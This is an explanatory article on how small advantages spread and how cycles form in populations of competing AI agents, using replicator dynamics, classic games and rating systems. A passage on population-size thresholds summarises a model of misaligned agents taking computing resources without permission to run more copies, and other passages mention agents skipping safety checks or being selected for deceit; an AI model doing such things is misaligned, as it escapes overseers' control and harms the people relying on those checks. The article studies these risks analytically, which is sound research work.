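# How small advantages spread through populations of competing agents, and when strategies form cycles

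## Games, populations of strategies and undesirable equilibria

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies large groups of players who compete and copy whatever has worked for others. Biologists have used it to explain conflict between animals, and social scientists to explain cooperation and social norms among people. Its main questions are which strategies become common, which disappear, and whether the group's members end up better or worse off. Even a slight advantage can have a large effect, because other players copy the strategy that produced it. In the last few years, researchers have begun to study the same questions for AI agents, meaning language-model programs that negotiate, trade and plan for their users.

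In a small market, agents running on a stronger AI model got better prices than agents running on a weaker one. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let agents running on its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel runs of this market. In two runs, every agent used Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median item sold for $12.

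Suppose the people with Haiku notice this and switch. Once everyone has Opus, the seller's $2.68 and the buyer's $2.45 almost cancel, and prices return to within 23 cents of what they would have been if everyone had used Haiku. Someone who sells as often as they buy gains nothing on price.

This last step is calculated from Anthropic's estimates. The company did not test copying, and no run used Haiku alone. The calculation also leaves out the number of deals, and Opus users closed about two more each than Haiku users. Some of those extra deals may have come at the Haiku users' expense, but if better agents find trades that weaker ones miss, a general switch could leave everyone better off. It is also unclear whether people would switch, because they can copy success only if they can see it. Participants rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, and of the 28 people who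 had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

### Payoff tables and equilibria

A strategy is a complete rule for how to play a game. In studies of AI, a strategy is often one trained agent. A payoff table lists the result of every strategy against every other. The table below turns the Anthropic market into a game in which each person sells one item and buys one. The $5.13 is the sum of the two price effects. The $1 fee for using the stronger agent is invented for the example.

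| Own agent | Others use the weaker agent | Others use the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | $0 | −$5.13 |
| Stronger | +$4.13 | −$1.00 |

The stronger agent pays better whatever the others do. If the others use the weaker agent, a player with the stronger one gains $4.13 instead of nothing. If the others use the stronger agent, a player who also uses it loses $1 instead of $5.13. So everyone switches, and everyone ends up $1 poorer than when they all used the weaker agent. A player who switched back alone would lose even more.

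A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If u(t, s) is the payoff to a player who uses strategy t while everyone else uses s, then "everyone uses s" is a Nash equilibrium when u(s, s) is at least as large as u(t, s) for every alternative t. For a population, equilibrium means a state in which the shares of the strategies stop changing.

The outcome in this example depends on the size of the fee. Call the edge e and the fee c. If c is larger than e, nobody switches. If c is zero, everyone switches and ends up where they started. The switch attracts each person and leaves everyone poorer only if c is between zero and e. Without the fee the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so an edge that spreads can move money between players but cannot make all of them poorer. Everyone can lose only in a general-sum game, in which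 the total can rise or fall. Arms races and the depletion of shared resources are examples, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists both as cases in which selfishly optimal choices can hurt even the agent who makes them.

*Institutional AI* (2026) compares an equilibrium with the social optimum, the outcome with the highest total payoff. That comparison is somewhat loose, because a total can fall while a few players do very well. It is more useful here to call an equilibrium undesirable only if all or most participants do worse in it than in another state they could reach.

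People easily mistake a general-sum game for a zero-sum one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine language models haggle over real consumer products, with each model playing buyer and seller against every other, and treated the bargaining as zero-sum. But only the price of a completed sale is zero-sum, because when a negotiation collapses, both sides lose a trade they may have wanted. OpenAI's o3 was the best of the nine at moving prices its way, yet it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 was a little weaker on price but made the largest total profit as a seller, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5, the weakest model, so copying the best haggler would not have maximized a seller's profit.

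### Rankings and cycles

With two strategies there is not much to rank. With three or more, it matters whether the relation "beats" is transitive. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, and the strategies form a ladder from worst to best. Rock, paper, scissors is the standard example of an intransitive, or cyclic, game:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
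|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In a population of rock players, the first paper player has the largest advantage possible in the game, and paper spreads as others copy it. As paper becomes more common, scissors does better and spreads in turn, followed by rock again. No strategy can remain the only one in the population once the other two are available. At equilibrium, each strategy makes up a third of the population and all earn zero. Whether a population settles there or keeps cycling depends on how its members copy each other.

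Average scores can hide cycles among strategies. In a field with extra scissors players, rock has the highest average score, so a league table would rank it as the best strategy. In the haggling experiments, larger Qwen2.5 models tended to get better deals. This suggests a ranking by size, but averages alone cannot rule out cycles among the individual pairings. Many games probably contain both rankings and cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) describes them as layers of skill, with cycles among the strategies inside each layer.

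### Three places where an advantage can snowball

An advantage snowballs when having it makes it easier to gain more. Within a single match of a team battle game such as League of Legends or Dota 2, the side with an early lead tends to extend it. *How Gold to Make the Golden Snitch* (2024) calculates how large a late reward should be to keep such matches uncertain.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents that train against each other exploit each other's weaknesses. Over rounds of training, each agent has to fix its own weaknesses, which gives the other something harder to learn from. This process helped to produce the superhuman Go program AlphaGo through self-play, in which an agent trains against itself.

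Finally, a strategy's advantage can compound, because when the strategy does well, more people use it and can pass it on. In the replicator equation, the standard formula for this process, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate proportional to both its current share and how far its payoff exceeds the average.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. The bargaining advantage in the first table never grows during a negotiation, but it could still spread to everyone through copying. Early leads might decide every match in a game whose strategies form a cycle, yet no strategy would take over. In training, an agent that beats its latest predecessor may lose to an older one, so naive self-play can fail even when the cycle is simple. *Game Arena* (2026) has language models play one another at chess, poker and the bluffing game Werewolf, including 900,000 hands in the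 poker benchmark. Results like these can be used to fill in a payoff table, but they don't show whether users will drop the losing model.

### What makes a population open

Both tables describe a closed population with a fixed list of strategies. A population of AI agents with many different owners would be open, and it would change in three ways. Newcomers can bring new strategies, which adds rows and columns to the table and may upset an old equilibrium, as the first paper player does among rock players. Owners can copy strategies that work, which changes each strategy's share of the population. Developers can also keep retraining the agents already in use, which changes the numbers in the table.

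All of this could happen quickly. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can copy software at will and rewrite or recombine its parts, and that new prompts can change agents' behaviour without retraining. They also distinguish selection from competition. Agents may compete fiercely in a market, but if nobody ever replaces or adjusts them, nothing spreads. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the same work, *New Report*, lists competition, repeated deployment and continual learning as the pressures that may favour undesirable behaviour.

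### How researchers stated the concern about AI agents

Three works from 2024 and 2025 describe how such a process might go wrong among AI agents, each focusing on a somewhat different advantage.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI assistants can gain an advantage through commitment. Its chapter on cooperation gives the example of two friends with different tastes whose assistants must agree on a restaurant. The assistant that binds itself to a choice first gets its way, so the most successful assistants will be those that commit "the *fastest* and the *hardest*", and rival providers may enter an arms race. The chapter compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window to force the other to swerve.

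The example only partly supports the argument. Once most drivers refuse to swerve, a driver does better by swerving than by crashing, so stubbornness should stop spreading before every driver is stubborn. The same limit doesn't apply to speed, because being first is an advantage however fast the others are.

Hammond and colleagues warn that developers who select agents for doing better than other agents, rather than simply for doing well, may end up favouring aggressive or deceitful dispositions. They add that a population may never reach an equilibrium. For example, one common learning rule reliably finds the best policy for a lone agent under modest conditions, but can cycle when several agents use it.

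*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that more capable assistants get better deals, and that this advantage is multiplied because assistants can bargain far more often than people can. As each user seeks the best terms, the paper expects pressure towards "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency trading on stock exchanges. It does not treat this as plainly bad, since the extra computing might go into finding agreements that suit people better. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later work by several of the same authors, describes a clearer route to harm, in which agents that skip safety checks may drive out agents that run them, because the checks take time and computing power.

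The evidence behind these statements is thin, and the three earlier works share their main example. On 6 May 2010, US stocks lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes and soon regained most of it. Gabriel and colleagues report that many experts blame trading algorithms, and Tomašev and colleagues, in *Virtual Agent Economies*, also describe algorithms as the trigger. Hammond and colleagues are more careful, noting that later studies concluded that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. On any of these accounts, the crash was a feedback loop among programs already in the market, and it does not show a strategy spreading because others copied it.

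The rest of the evidence is uneven. Gabriel and colleagues cite ticket-buying software and models in which cooperation, once lost, is hard to restore, but no experiment with competing assistants. *Virtual Agent Economies* bases its claim about unequal agents on the haggling study by Zhu and colleagues, and calls such work preliminary. Its discussion of high-frequency negotiation is conjecture. Hammond and colleagues cite the most relevant evidence, an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language-model agents passed successful strategies on to later generations. Cooperation held up among Claude agents but declined among GPT-4 agents. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on unstable dynamics has used small, abstract games and simple learners.

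Anthropic's market has since added evidence from trades of real goods between real owners that better agents get better prices, though *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) still describes the evidence of losses for weaker agents as early. These bargaining results show who wins when unequal agents meet, but not what happens next, and the literature raises two different fears about that. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns of an ever-widening digital divide, which would require the better agents to stay with those who can afford them. The other fear is that the better agents displace the rest, which would require nearly everyone to get them. Gabriel and colleagues note that billionaires and median earners use the same search engines, which is a reason to expect wide access to agents too. But a steady supply of new and expensive models could still keep the divide open.

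We therefore need evidence on when a strategy with a small advantage takes over a population, and when the result is worse for most members than another state they could have reached.

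## Theory: how a small advantage spreads through a population

A strategy takes over a population by growing faster than its rivals. Evolutionary game theory describes this growth with a single equation. Under this equation, a population can end up in its best state or its worst, depending on the payoff table.

### The replicator equation

Suppose the number of players using strategy i grows at a rate equal to the strategy's expected payoff, fᵢ. The population as a whole then grows at the average payoff of all its members, φ. A strategy gains share only if it outgrows the population, so its share xᵢ changes at the rate

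dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)

This is the replicator equation. The term fᵢ is strategy i's average payoff, found by multiplying its payoff against each opposing strategy by that strategy's share of the population and adding the results. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) state in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the equation assumes an infinitely large population whose members meet at random. It therefore leaves out luck and any choice of partner.

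For two strategies A and B, with x as the share of A, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B)

The last factor is A's edge over B. The factor x(1 − x) is small when almost nobody uses A, because there are few users to copy, and when almost everybody does, because few players are left to switch.

This equation also applies when strategies spread by copying instead of reproduction. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) derives it from a model in which each player plays one game against a random opponent. A randomly chosen player then compares payoffs with another and, if the other did better, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. A switch can happen only when the two use different strategies, which has a probability proportional to x(1 − x). Among these pairs, some players switch from A to B and others from B to A.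 Because the chance of switching is proportional to the gap, the net flow depends only on the difference between the two strategies' average payoffs, as in the equation above.

Other copying rules give other equations. Hofbauer and Sigmund discuss one in which players always adopt the strategy with the higher payoff. With two strategies, an advantage of a thousandth of a point then spreads as fast as a huge one, as long as players can tell which strategy is ahead.

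### The donation game

In the donation game, each player can help the other. Helping costs the helper 0.1 and gives the other player 1.

| | Other player helps | Other player does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Do not help | 1 | 0 |

Let y be the share of non-helpers. A non-helper meets a helper with probability 1 − y, so its expected payoff is 1 − y. A helper's expected payoff is 1 − y − 0.1, because helping lowers its payoff by 0.1. Non-helpers therefore always get 0.1 more, whatever the others do, and the replicator equation becomes dy/dt = 0.1y(1 − y).

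The ratio of non-helpers to helpers grows exponentially, at a rate of 0.1 per time unit. For non-helpers to go from 1% to 99% of the population, the ratio must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so the change takes 9.19 / 0.1, or about 92 time units.

| Time | Share of non-helpers | Payoff of a non-helper | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.891 |
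| 24 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 46 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 68 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 92 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.009 |

Under Fontanari's copying rule, 92 time units correspond to about 101 rounds. In each round, every player gets one chance, on average, to copy another player. The size of the advantage affects only the speed of the change, so if the cost of helping were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the change would take ten times as long but have the same outcome.

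Even the non-helpers end up worse off. A non-helper's payoff falls from 0.99 at the start to 0.01 at the end, far below the 0.9 that everyone would earn if everyone helped. The market example in the previous section has the same structure.

### Why selection need not raise the average

In the donation game, meeting a helper is worth 1 to everybody, including non-helpers. That 1 is in both rows of the left-hand column, so it cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the general rule that adding the same amount to every entry in a column leaves the replicator equation unchanged. If help were worth 1,000 instead of 1, the shares of helpers and non-helpers would follow the same path, though the population would lose about a thousand times as much.

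A spreading strategy changes the population's average payoff in two ways. Players who switch to it get a higher payoff, which raises the average. Their switch also changes other players' payoffs, which can raise or lower the average. For example, when half the population in the donation game has stopped helping, another 2.5% of the population stops in the next time unit. Each of them saves 0.1, which adds 0.0025 to the average. Each also withdraws help worth 1 from another player, which subtracts 0.025, ten times as much as the savings add.

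Hofbauer and Sigmund describe partnership games, in which both players receive the same payoff from every encounter. In these games, selection raises the population's average payoff, and the stable states are local peaks of that average. A population can still end up on a low peak, because its average payoff would first have to fall before it could reach a higher one.

### The stag hunt

A strategy's advantage is constant in the donation game, but in many games it depends on how many players already use the strategy. *Density games* describes this as a fitness landscape that changes as the population moves over it.

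The stag hunt is the standard example. Two players who hunt stag together get 4 each. A player who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If x is the share of stag hunters, a stag hunter expects 4x and a hare hunter 3, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3)

Stag hunting spreads when stag hunters make up more than 75% of the population and declines when they make up less. Suppose one population starts with 76% stag hunters and another with 74%. Their average payoffs start at 3.03 and 2.97. After about seven time units, stag hunters make up 99% of the first population, and its average payoff approaches 4. Hare hunters make up 99% of the second population after about six time units. Its average payoff first falls to 2.44, because the remaining stag hunters often catch nothing, and then recovers to 3.

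Which strategy has the advantage in a stag hunt depends on how common each one is. A shift of two percentage points can decide where the population ends up, and that shift may have a cause unrelated to the merits of either strategy.

According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, competition between two strategies can have only three outcomes, apart from an exact tie. One strategy may displace the other, as in the donation game. The winner may depend on the starting shares, as in the stag hunt. Or the two may settle into a stable mixture because each does better than the other when rare, as in the game of chicken.

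### Increasing returns

Economists studying technology found the same feedback, in which an option's payoff depends on its popularity. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers have no preference for left or right, but each side becomes safer as more people drive on it. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it.

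Arthur's main model adds people with different tastes. Two technologies, A and B, compete for many adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people choose it. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. As long as neither technology is more than ten adopters ahead, people follow their own tastes, and the lead rises and falls at random, like the score in a coin-tossing game. Once one technology is 11 ahead, even people who prefer the other do better by joining the majority, so the lead can only grow. With these numbers, it takes 121 adopters on average for one technology to get 11 ahead, and chance alone decides which one does.

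When returns diminish instead, a lead shrinks on its own. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Early accidents therefore average out, and market shares are predictable.

Increasing returns can also lock in the worse technology even when chance plays no part. Suppose all adopters are alike, and that technology A has a payoff of 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while B has a payoff of 5 plus 3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A, since 10 is more than 5. This makes A even better for the second person, and so on, so nobody ever tries B. If everyone had chosen B, every adopter from the fourth onward would have been better off.

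In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the later version of this work, expectations about others' choices can make lock-in more likely, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo it. The 1983 model, however, assumes that adopters keep the machine they bought. Someone who can replace an AI agent's software in an afternoon is less tied to a past choice, although the software's value may still depend on what everyone else uses.

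### Thresholds in population size

The replicator equation tracks each strategy's share of the population but leaves out the total number of players, which sometimes matters too. Some species do better in larger groups, so a small group dies out where a large one would have grown. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to misaligned AI agents that obtain computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents. The population grows if it adds agents faster than it loses them to detection, shutdown or exhausted budgets. If the agents work separately, doubling their number doubles both the additions and the losses, so whether the population grows depends only on how capable each agent is. If they work together and larger groups succeed more often, there can be a critical size below which the population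 shrinks and above which it grows, even though the individual agents are equally capable in both cases.

In one worked example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts but would need to succeed in 20% to sustain itself. The critical size is then about 463 agents, so a laboratory that tested only 16 would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that larger populations were safe.

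The exact critical size means little because it depends heavily on how much agents gain from working together, which Crawley and Tanaka estimate from published results on a security benchmark with only 1, 4 and 16 agents. Their formula gives a critical size of about 1,800 agents with their lowest estimate of this gain and about 90 with their highest. They also show that the threshold can disappear if a shared bottleneck limits what a large group can do, and that congestion can add an upper limit beyond which the population shrinks again. They present the model as a toy theory and do not claim that any current population is near a threshold.

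### When a spreading advantage does harm

Snowballing can also raise the average payoff. If helping in the donation game earned the helper 0.1 instead of costing 0.1, helping would spread from 1% to 99% in the same 92 time units, and the average payoff would rise from 0.011 to 1.089. The winning strategy's share grows identically in both games, so the shares alone can't be used to tell them apart.

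The two versions differ in how the spreading strategy affects others. Suppose a strategy gains its user e in each encounter and costs the other player h. It spreads if e is positive. Once everyone uses it, each person's payoff has changed by e − h, so a strategy that harms others makes everyone worse off only if h is larger than e. In the donation game, e is 0.1 and h is 1. In the market example, e is $4.13 and h is $5.13, and the difference is the $1 fee.

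This helps distinguish cases that look alike. Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI agents that skip safety checks will drive out those that run them. If the checks mainly protect other people, the case resembles the donation game. If they mainly protect the agent's own user, skipping them should not give an agent an advantage for long, at least where users can see the results. A better method of finding trades that both sides want has a negative h, and its spread is beneficial.

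The outcome also depends on whether anything stops the strategy from spreading. Suppose that in the game of chicken a stubborn driver gains 1 from a driver who swerves, who loses 1. Two stubborn drivers lose 10 each, and two drivers who both swerve get nothing. Stubbornness then spreads only until 10% of drivers are stubborn. At that point both kinds of driver average −0.1, compared with 0 if everyone swerved and −10 if nobody did, so the limit on spreading reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. A counter-strategy can also replace the spreading strategy entirely and then be replaced by another, as in rock, paper, scissors.

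The harm lasts only if it is difficult to reverse, and the difficulty differs between the stag hunt and the donation game. In a population of hare hunters, a lone stag hunter gives up 3, and a subsidy of 1 for hunting stag would change nothing because it lowers the threshold only from 75% to 50%. But if enough people switched together once, stag hunting would sustain itself. In the donation game, a subsidy of just over 0.1 makes helping spread from any starting point, but non-helpers begin to take over again as soon as it stops, so the subsidy, or a small penalty for not helping, has to be permanent.

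Lock-in harms a population only when a better alternative exists. Driving on the left is at least as locked in as hunting hare in the stag hunt, but it is harmless because driving on the right would be no better.

### Whether populations reach bad equilibria

A game may have a bad equilibrium that no population ever reaches. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) use this point to criticize a large part of algorithmic game theory. The price of anarchy is the total cost in a game's worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. It is usually studied in congestion games, where players choose among resources such as roads, and each resource gets slower as more players use it. Researchers have proved that when delays increase linearly with traffic, the total cost in the worst equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the lowest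 possible, and textbook examples reach that limit.

Piliouras and colleagues proved that the worst equilibria in those textbook examples are unstable. The bound of 2.5 is correct, but it describes states that players almost never reach if they learn by gradually shifting towards choices that are better for them. In one example with three players, every path that starts with players mixing their choices moves away from the worst equilibrium.

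This is a good objection to anyone who infers danger from the mere existence of a bad equilibrium, but it does not apply to the donation game or the stag hunt. The textbook examples are unstable because their designers had to set the costs so that players were exactly indifferent between a good and a bad choice. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who switches alone loses. A lone helper among non-helpers loses 0.1, and a lone stag hunter among hare hunters loses 3. Piliouras and colleagues note that ordinary strict equilibria attract nearby populations.

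Strict equilibria are also stable under processes other than the replicator equation. Sandholm (2012) proves in *Local Stability of Strict Equilibria under Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that a strict equilibrium is stable under any smooth process in which, near the equilibrium, the growth of strategies stays clearly correlated with their payoffs. The result covers many forms of copying, as well as processes in which players compare strategies directly without copying anyone.

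Stability only means that a population stays near an equilibrium once it is close, so we also need to know which starting points lead there. Non-helping takes over from any starting point with some non-helpers. Hare hunting takes over from three quarters of the possible starting shares, so if all shares were equally likely, the expected final payoff would be 3.25, when the best possible is 4. But real populations don't start at random shares. One that has always hunted stag will keep doing so until a quarter of its members switch to hare, even though the worse equilibrium, where everyone hunts hare, is also stable.

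Piliouras and colleagues also show that looking only at equilibria can be too optimistic. In one example, drivers choose between two identical roads on which the delay grows as the p-th power of the traffic. At the only equilibrium, half the drivers use each road, which also minimizes the average delay. But if drivers react too strongly to the previous day's delays, too many of them move to the faster road, which becomes the slower one, and the next day they move back. As the reactions get stronger, almost everyone ends up on the same road each day, and the average delay approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum, which is twice the optimum when p is 1 and 16 times when p is 4.

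The replicator equation cannot produce this result because it describes gradual, continuous adjustment, so it may be a poor guide to a population that copies success quickly and in large batches. Slower reactions would fix the problem in the two-road example, but Piliouras and colleagues doubt that independent agents would find the right speed, since it depends on the size of the whole population and on exactly how delays grow with traffic.

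### Repetition, reputation and local interaction

In the donation game above, strangers meet once, at random, and know nothing about each other. Relaxing any of these assumptions can reverse the result.

Suppose first that each pair plays ten rounds, and that some players, called conditional helpers, help in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Two conditional helpers who meet earn 9 each. A non-helper who meets a conditional helper earns 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the conditional helper loses 0.1. Conditional helping then spreads whenever its share of the population is above about 1.2%, so repetition turns the donation game into a kind of stag hunt with a very low threshold.

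The resulting cooperation is not entirely secure. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if selection would eliminate any small group of newcomers with a different strategy. The donation game is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, and *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games* (2019) cites proofs that no pure strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable. For example, when there are no non-helpers, unconditional helpers earn exactly as much as conditional helpers. Unconditional helpers can therefore become common by chance, and non-helpers can then exploit them.

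Repeated play also lets a group of players cooperate with each other. Li and Kendall (2015), in *On Nash Equilibrium and Evolutionarily Stable States*, prove that some players in a repeated game can gain by coordinating on strategies that react to each other's moves. This benefits the population only if the group's gain is not taken from everyone else.

Reputation can have the same effect as repeated meetings among players who never meet twice. Suppose helpers recognise non-helpers half the time and refuse to help those they recognise. Helping then spreads once more than 11% of players are helpers. If helpers recognised non-helpers less than 10% of the time, helping could not survive, because non-helpers would lose less from the occasional refusal than the 0.1 they save by never helping.

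Reputation depends on someone supplying information about AI developers, and whoever does so may need an incentive. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which users rely on commentators to tell them which developers are safe. In one version, commentators can pay to investigate the developers. If they do, users avoid unsafe products and the developers of those products earn nothing. If they guess instead, and are right only half the time, safe and unsafe developers get equal business, and the unsafe ones save the cost of safety unless a regulator punishes them. In the model's payoff table, a commentator whose advice users follow gains from investigating only if this costs less than the expected loss from a wrong recommendation.

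*Redefining Fitness* (2025) derives the replicator equation as an average over a very large population in which encounters are statistically independent, so a player's strategy is unrelated to its partner's. This assumption fails when neighbours copy each other or traders choose their partners. Suppose a player is paired with someone of the same type with probability r, and otherwise with a partner drawn at random. In the one-shot donation game, helpers then earn r − 0.1 more than non-helpers. If r is above 10%, helping takes over, reversing the original result. If any agent can deal with any other and nobody selects partners, r is close to zero and the original result holds.

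The same change has a much smaller effect in the stag hunt. When r is 10%, the threshold falls only from 75% to 72%, and it does not disappear until r reaches 75%.

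## Theory: cyclic strategies and how to measure them

Because many games probably contain both a ranking and cycles, researchers need a way to measure how much of each a payoff table contains.

### Splitting a payoff table into ratings and cycles

In a symmetric game, both players choose from the same strategies. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part, which ratings determine completely, and a purely cyclic part. A strategy's rating is its average payoff against every strategy in the pool, including itself. When two strategies play each other, the transitive part of the result is the difference between their ratings, and the rest is cyclic.

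Suppose A wins 90% of its games against B, B wins 90% against C, and C wins 60% against A. If we measure an advantage as the probability of winning minus one half, these advantages are 0.4, 0.4, and 0.1.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |

Subtracting the differences in ratings from the results leaves the same number in every pairing:

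| Pairing | Result | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| B against C | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| C against A | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The remainder is a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each win is worth 0.3. The top-rated strategy loses to the bottom-rated one because this 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 gap between their ratings. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original results (0.06 + 0.27 = 0.33). By this measure, the cyclic part makes up 82% of the table (0.27 / 0.33).

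The ratings are also a poor guide to how common each strategy is at equilibrium. A and C each make up four ninths of the population and B one ninth, so the bottom-rated strategy is as common as the top-rated one, and the middle one is the rarest.

A game can have a cyclic part without having a cycle. If A beat C by 0.2 instead of losing, the split would still give a cyclic part with a strength of 0.2, making up a third of the table, but A would beat both rivals and take over. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive only if differences in ratings reproduce every result exactly, which is much stricter than requiring only that the strategies can be ranked. Games that meet this stricter condition are called additive below.

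The ratings also depend on the pool. If someone adds an exact copy of C to the table above, A's rating falls to 0.05 and B's rises to 0.1, so B takes the lead even though no strategy has changed. *Decomposition of games* (2019) examines the problems such duplicates cause for methods of this kind. The equilibrium is more robust because the two copies of C split C's four ninths between them.

Copying successful strategies inevitably creates duplicates, but weighting each strategy by its current share accounts for them. In a symmetric zero-sum game the population's average payoff is always zero, so a strategy's weighted rating is exactly its growth rate in the replicator equation. The ratings show which strategies are spreading now, but they change as the shares change. At the equilibrium above, all three ratings are zero and the whole table counts as cyclic.

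No calculation can compensate for strategies missing from the table. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, a strategy that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was simply better.

### What Elo assumes

Arpad Elo designed the best-known rating system for chess, and many other games now use it. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the ratings of two players, the probability that i beats j is

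P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

After each game, the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was a surprise.

The formula assumes that one number describes a player's strength against everybody, and that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 (a 75% win rate), and B beats C at the same odds, then A must beat C at odds of 9 to 1 (90%). These assumptions rule out cycles, but also many games in which the players have a clear order.

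*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives a family of such games with three players. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is clearly first and player 3 last. But if every pair plays equally often, Elo sets the ratings so that each player's predicted number of wins matches the real one. In a round where every pair plays once, player 1 wins 1.1 games on average and player 2 wins 1.4, because player 2 beats player 3 so often. Elo therefore ranks player 2 first and gives it a 61% chance of beating player 1, when the true figure is 45%.

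The mistake matters for predicting takeovers. Suppose the three players are strategies with equal shares of a population. Strategy 2 grows four times as fast as strategy 1 at the start, because it profits most from strategy 3. But strategy 1 beats both of the others, so it keeps growing until it replaces them. Someone who relied on Elo or early growth would wrongly predict that strategy 2 would take over. The split by average payoffs is also wrong here, since it finds a cyclic part with a strength of 0.15 in a game that has no cycle.

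*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested Elo's assumption on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis and StarCraft, and rejected it for all of them. Yet in tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and the board game Renju, Elo predicted results better than a more complex model that can represent cycles. The paper attributes this to a shortage of data. The tennis records, for example, cover about 7,000 players who averaged roughly 50 matches each, so most pairs never met. With so little data, a model with more numbers to estimate makes larger errors. In the card game Hearthstone, with 27 competitors and thousands of games for each, the complex model did better. Good predictions from Elo are therefore weak evidence that a game has no cycles.

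Three players can violate a condition called stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. The condition fails whenever one player does at least as well against the stronger of the other two as against the weaker, which can happen even when all three have a clear order. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, estimate that more than 70% of the triples of StarCraft II players in their data violate the condition, but the share that form cycles may be lower.

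### The disc game

The disc game gives each strategy two numbers instead of one. If strategy i has the numbers (uᵢ, vᵢ), its advantage over strategy j is

uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

If v is 1 for every strategy, this is the difference between two ratings, as in Elo. With other values of v, it can describe cycles.

Each strategy's two numbers give its position on a plane. A strategy beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it around the origin. For two strategies at fixed distances from the origin, the advantage is largest when the lines joining them to the origin form a right angle. Strategies on the same line through the origin tie. Rock, paper and scissors are three points spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin.

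The earlier example with A, B and C fits on the plane if A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 0.4) and C at (−1, −0.1), which form a triangle around the origin. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a disc game is cyclic if the origin lies inside the shape enclosed by the strategies, and transitive if it lies outside. Moving C up to (−1, 0.2) makes A beat C by 0.2, as in the variant above, and leaves the origin outside the triangle. In the cyclic case, the equilibrium is the mixture whose average position is the origin.

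A single disc is enough for any zero-sum table with three strategies. Larger tables may need a sum of several, up to half the number of strategies. Bertrand and colleagues proved that splitting a table of log-odds this way gives at most one transitive disc. They count the game as mainly transitive if the largest disc is the transitive one. This method ranks their three-player example correctly.

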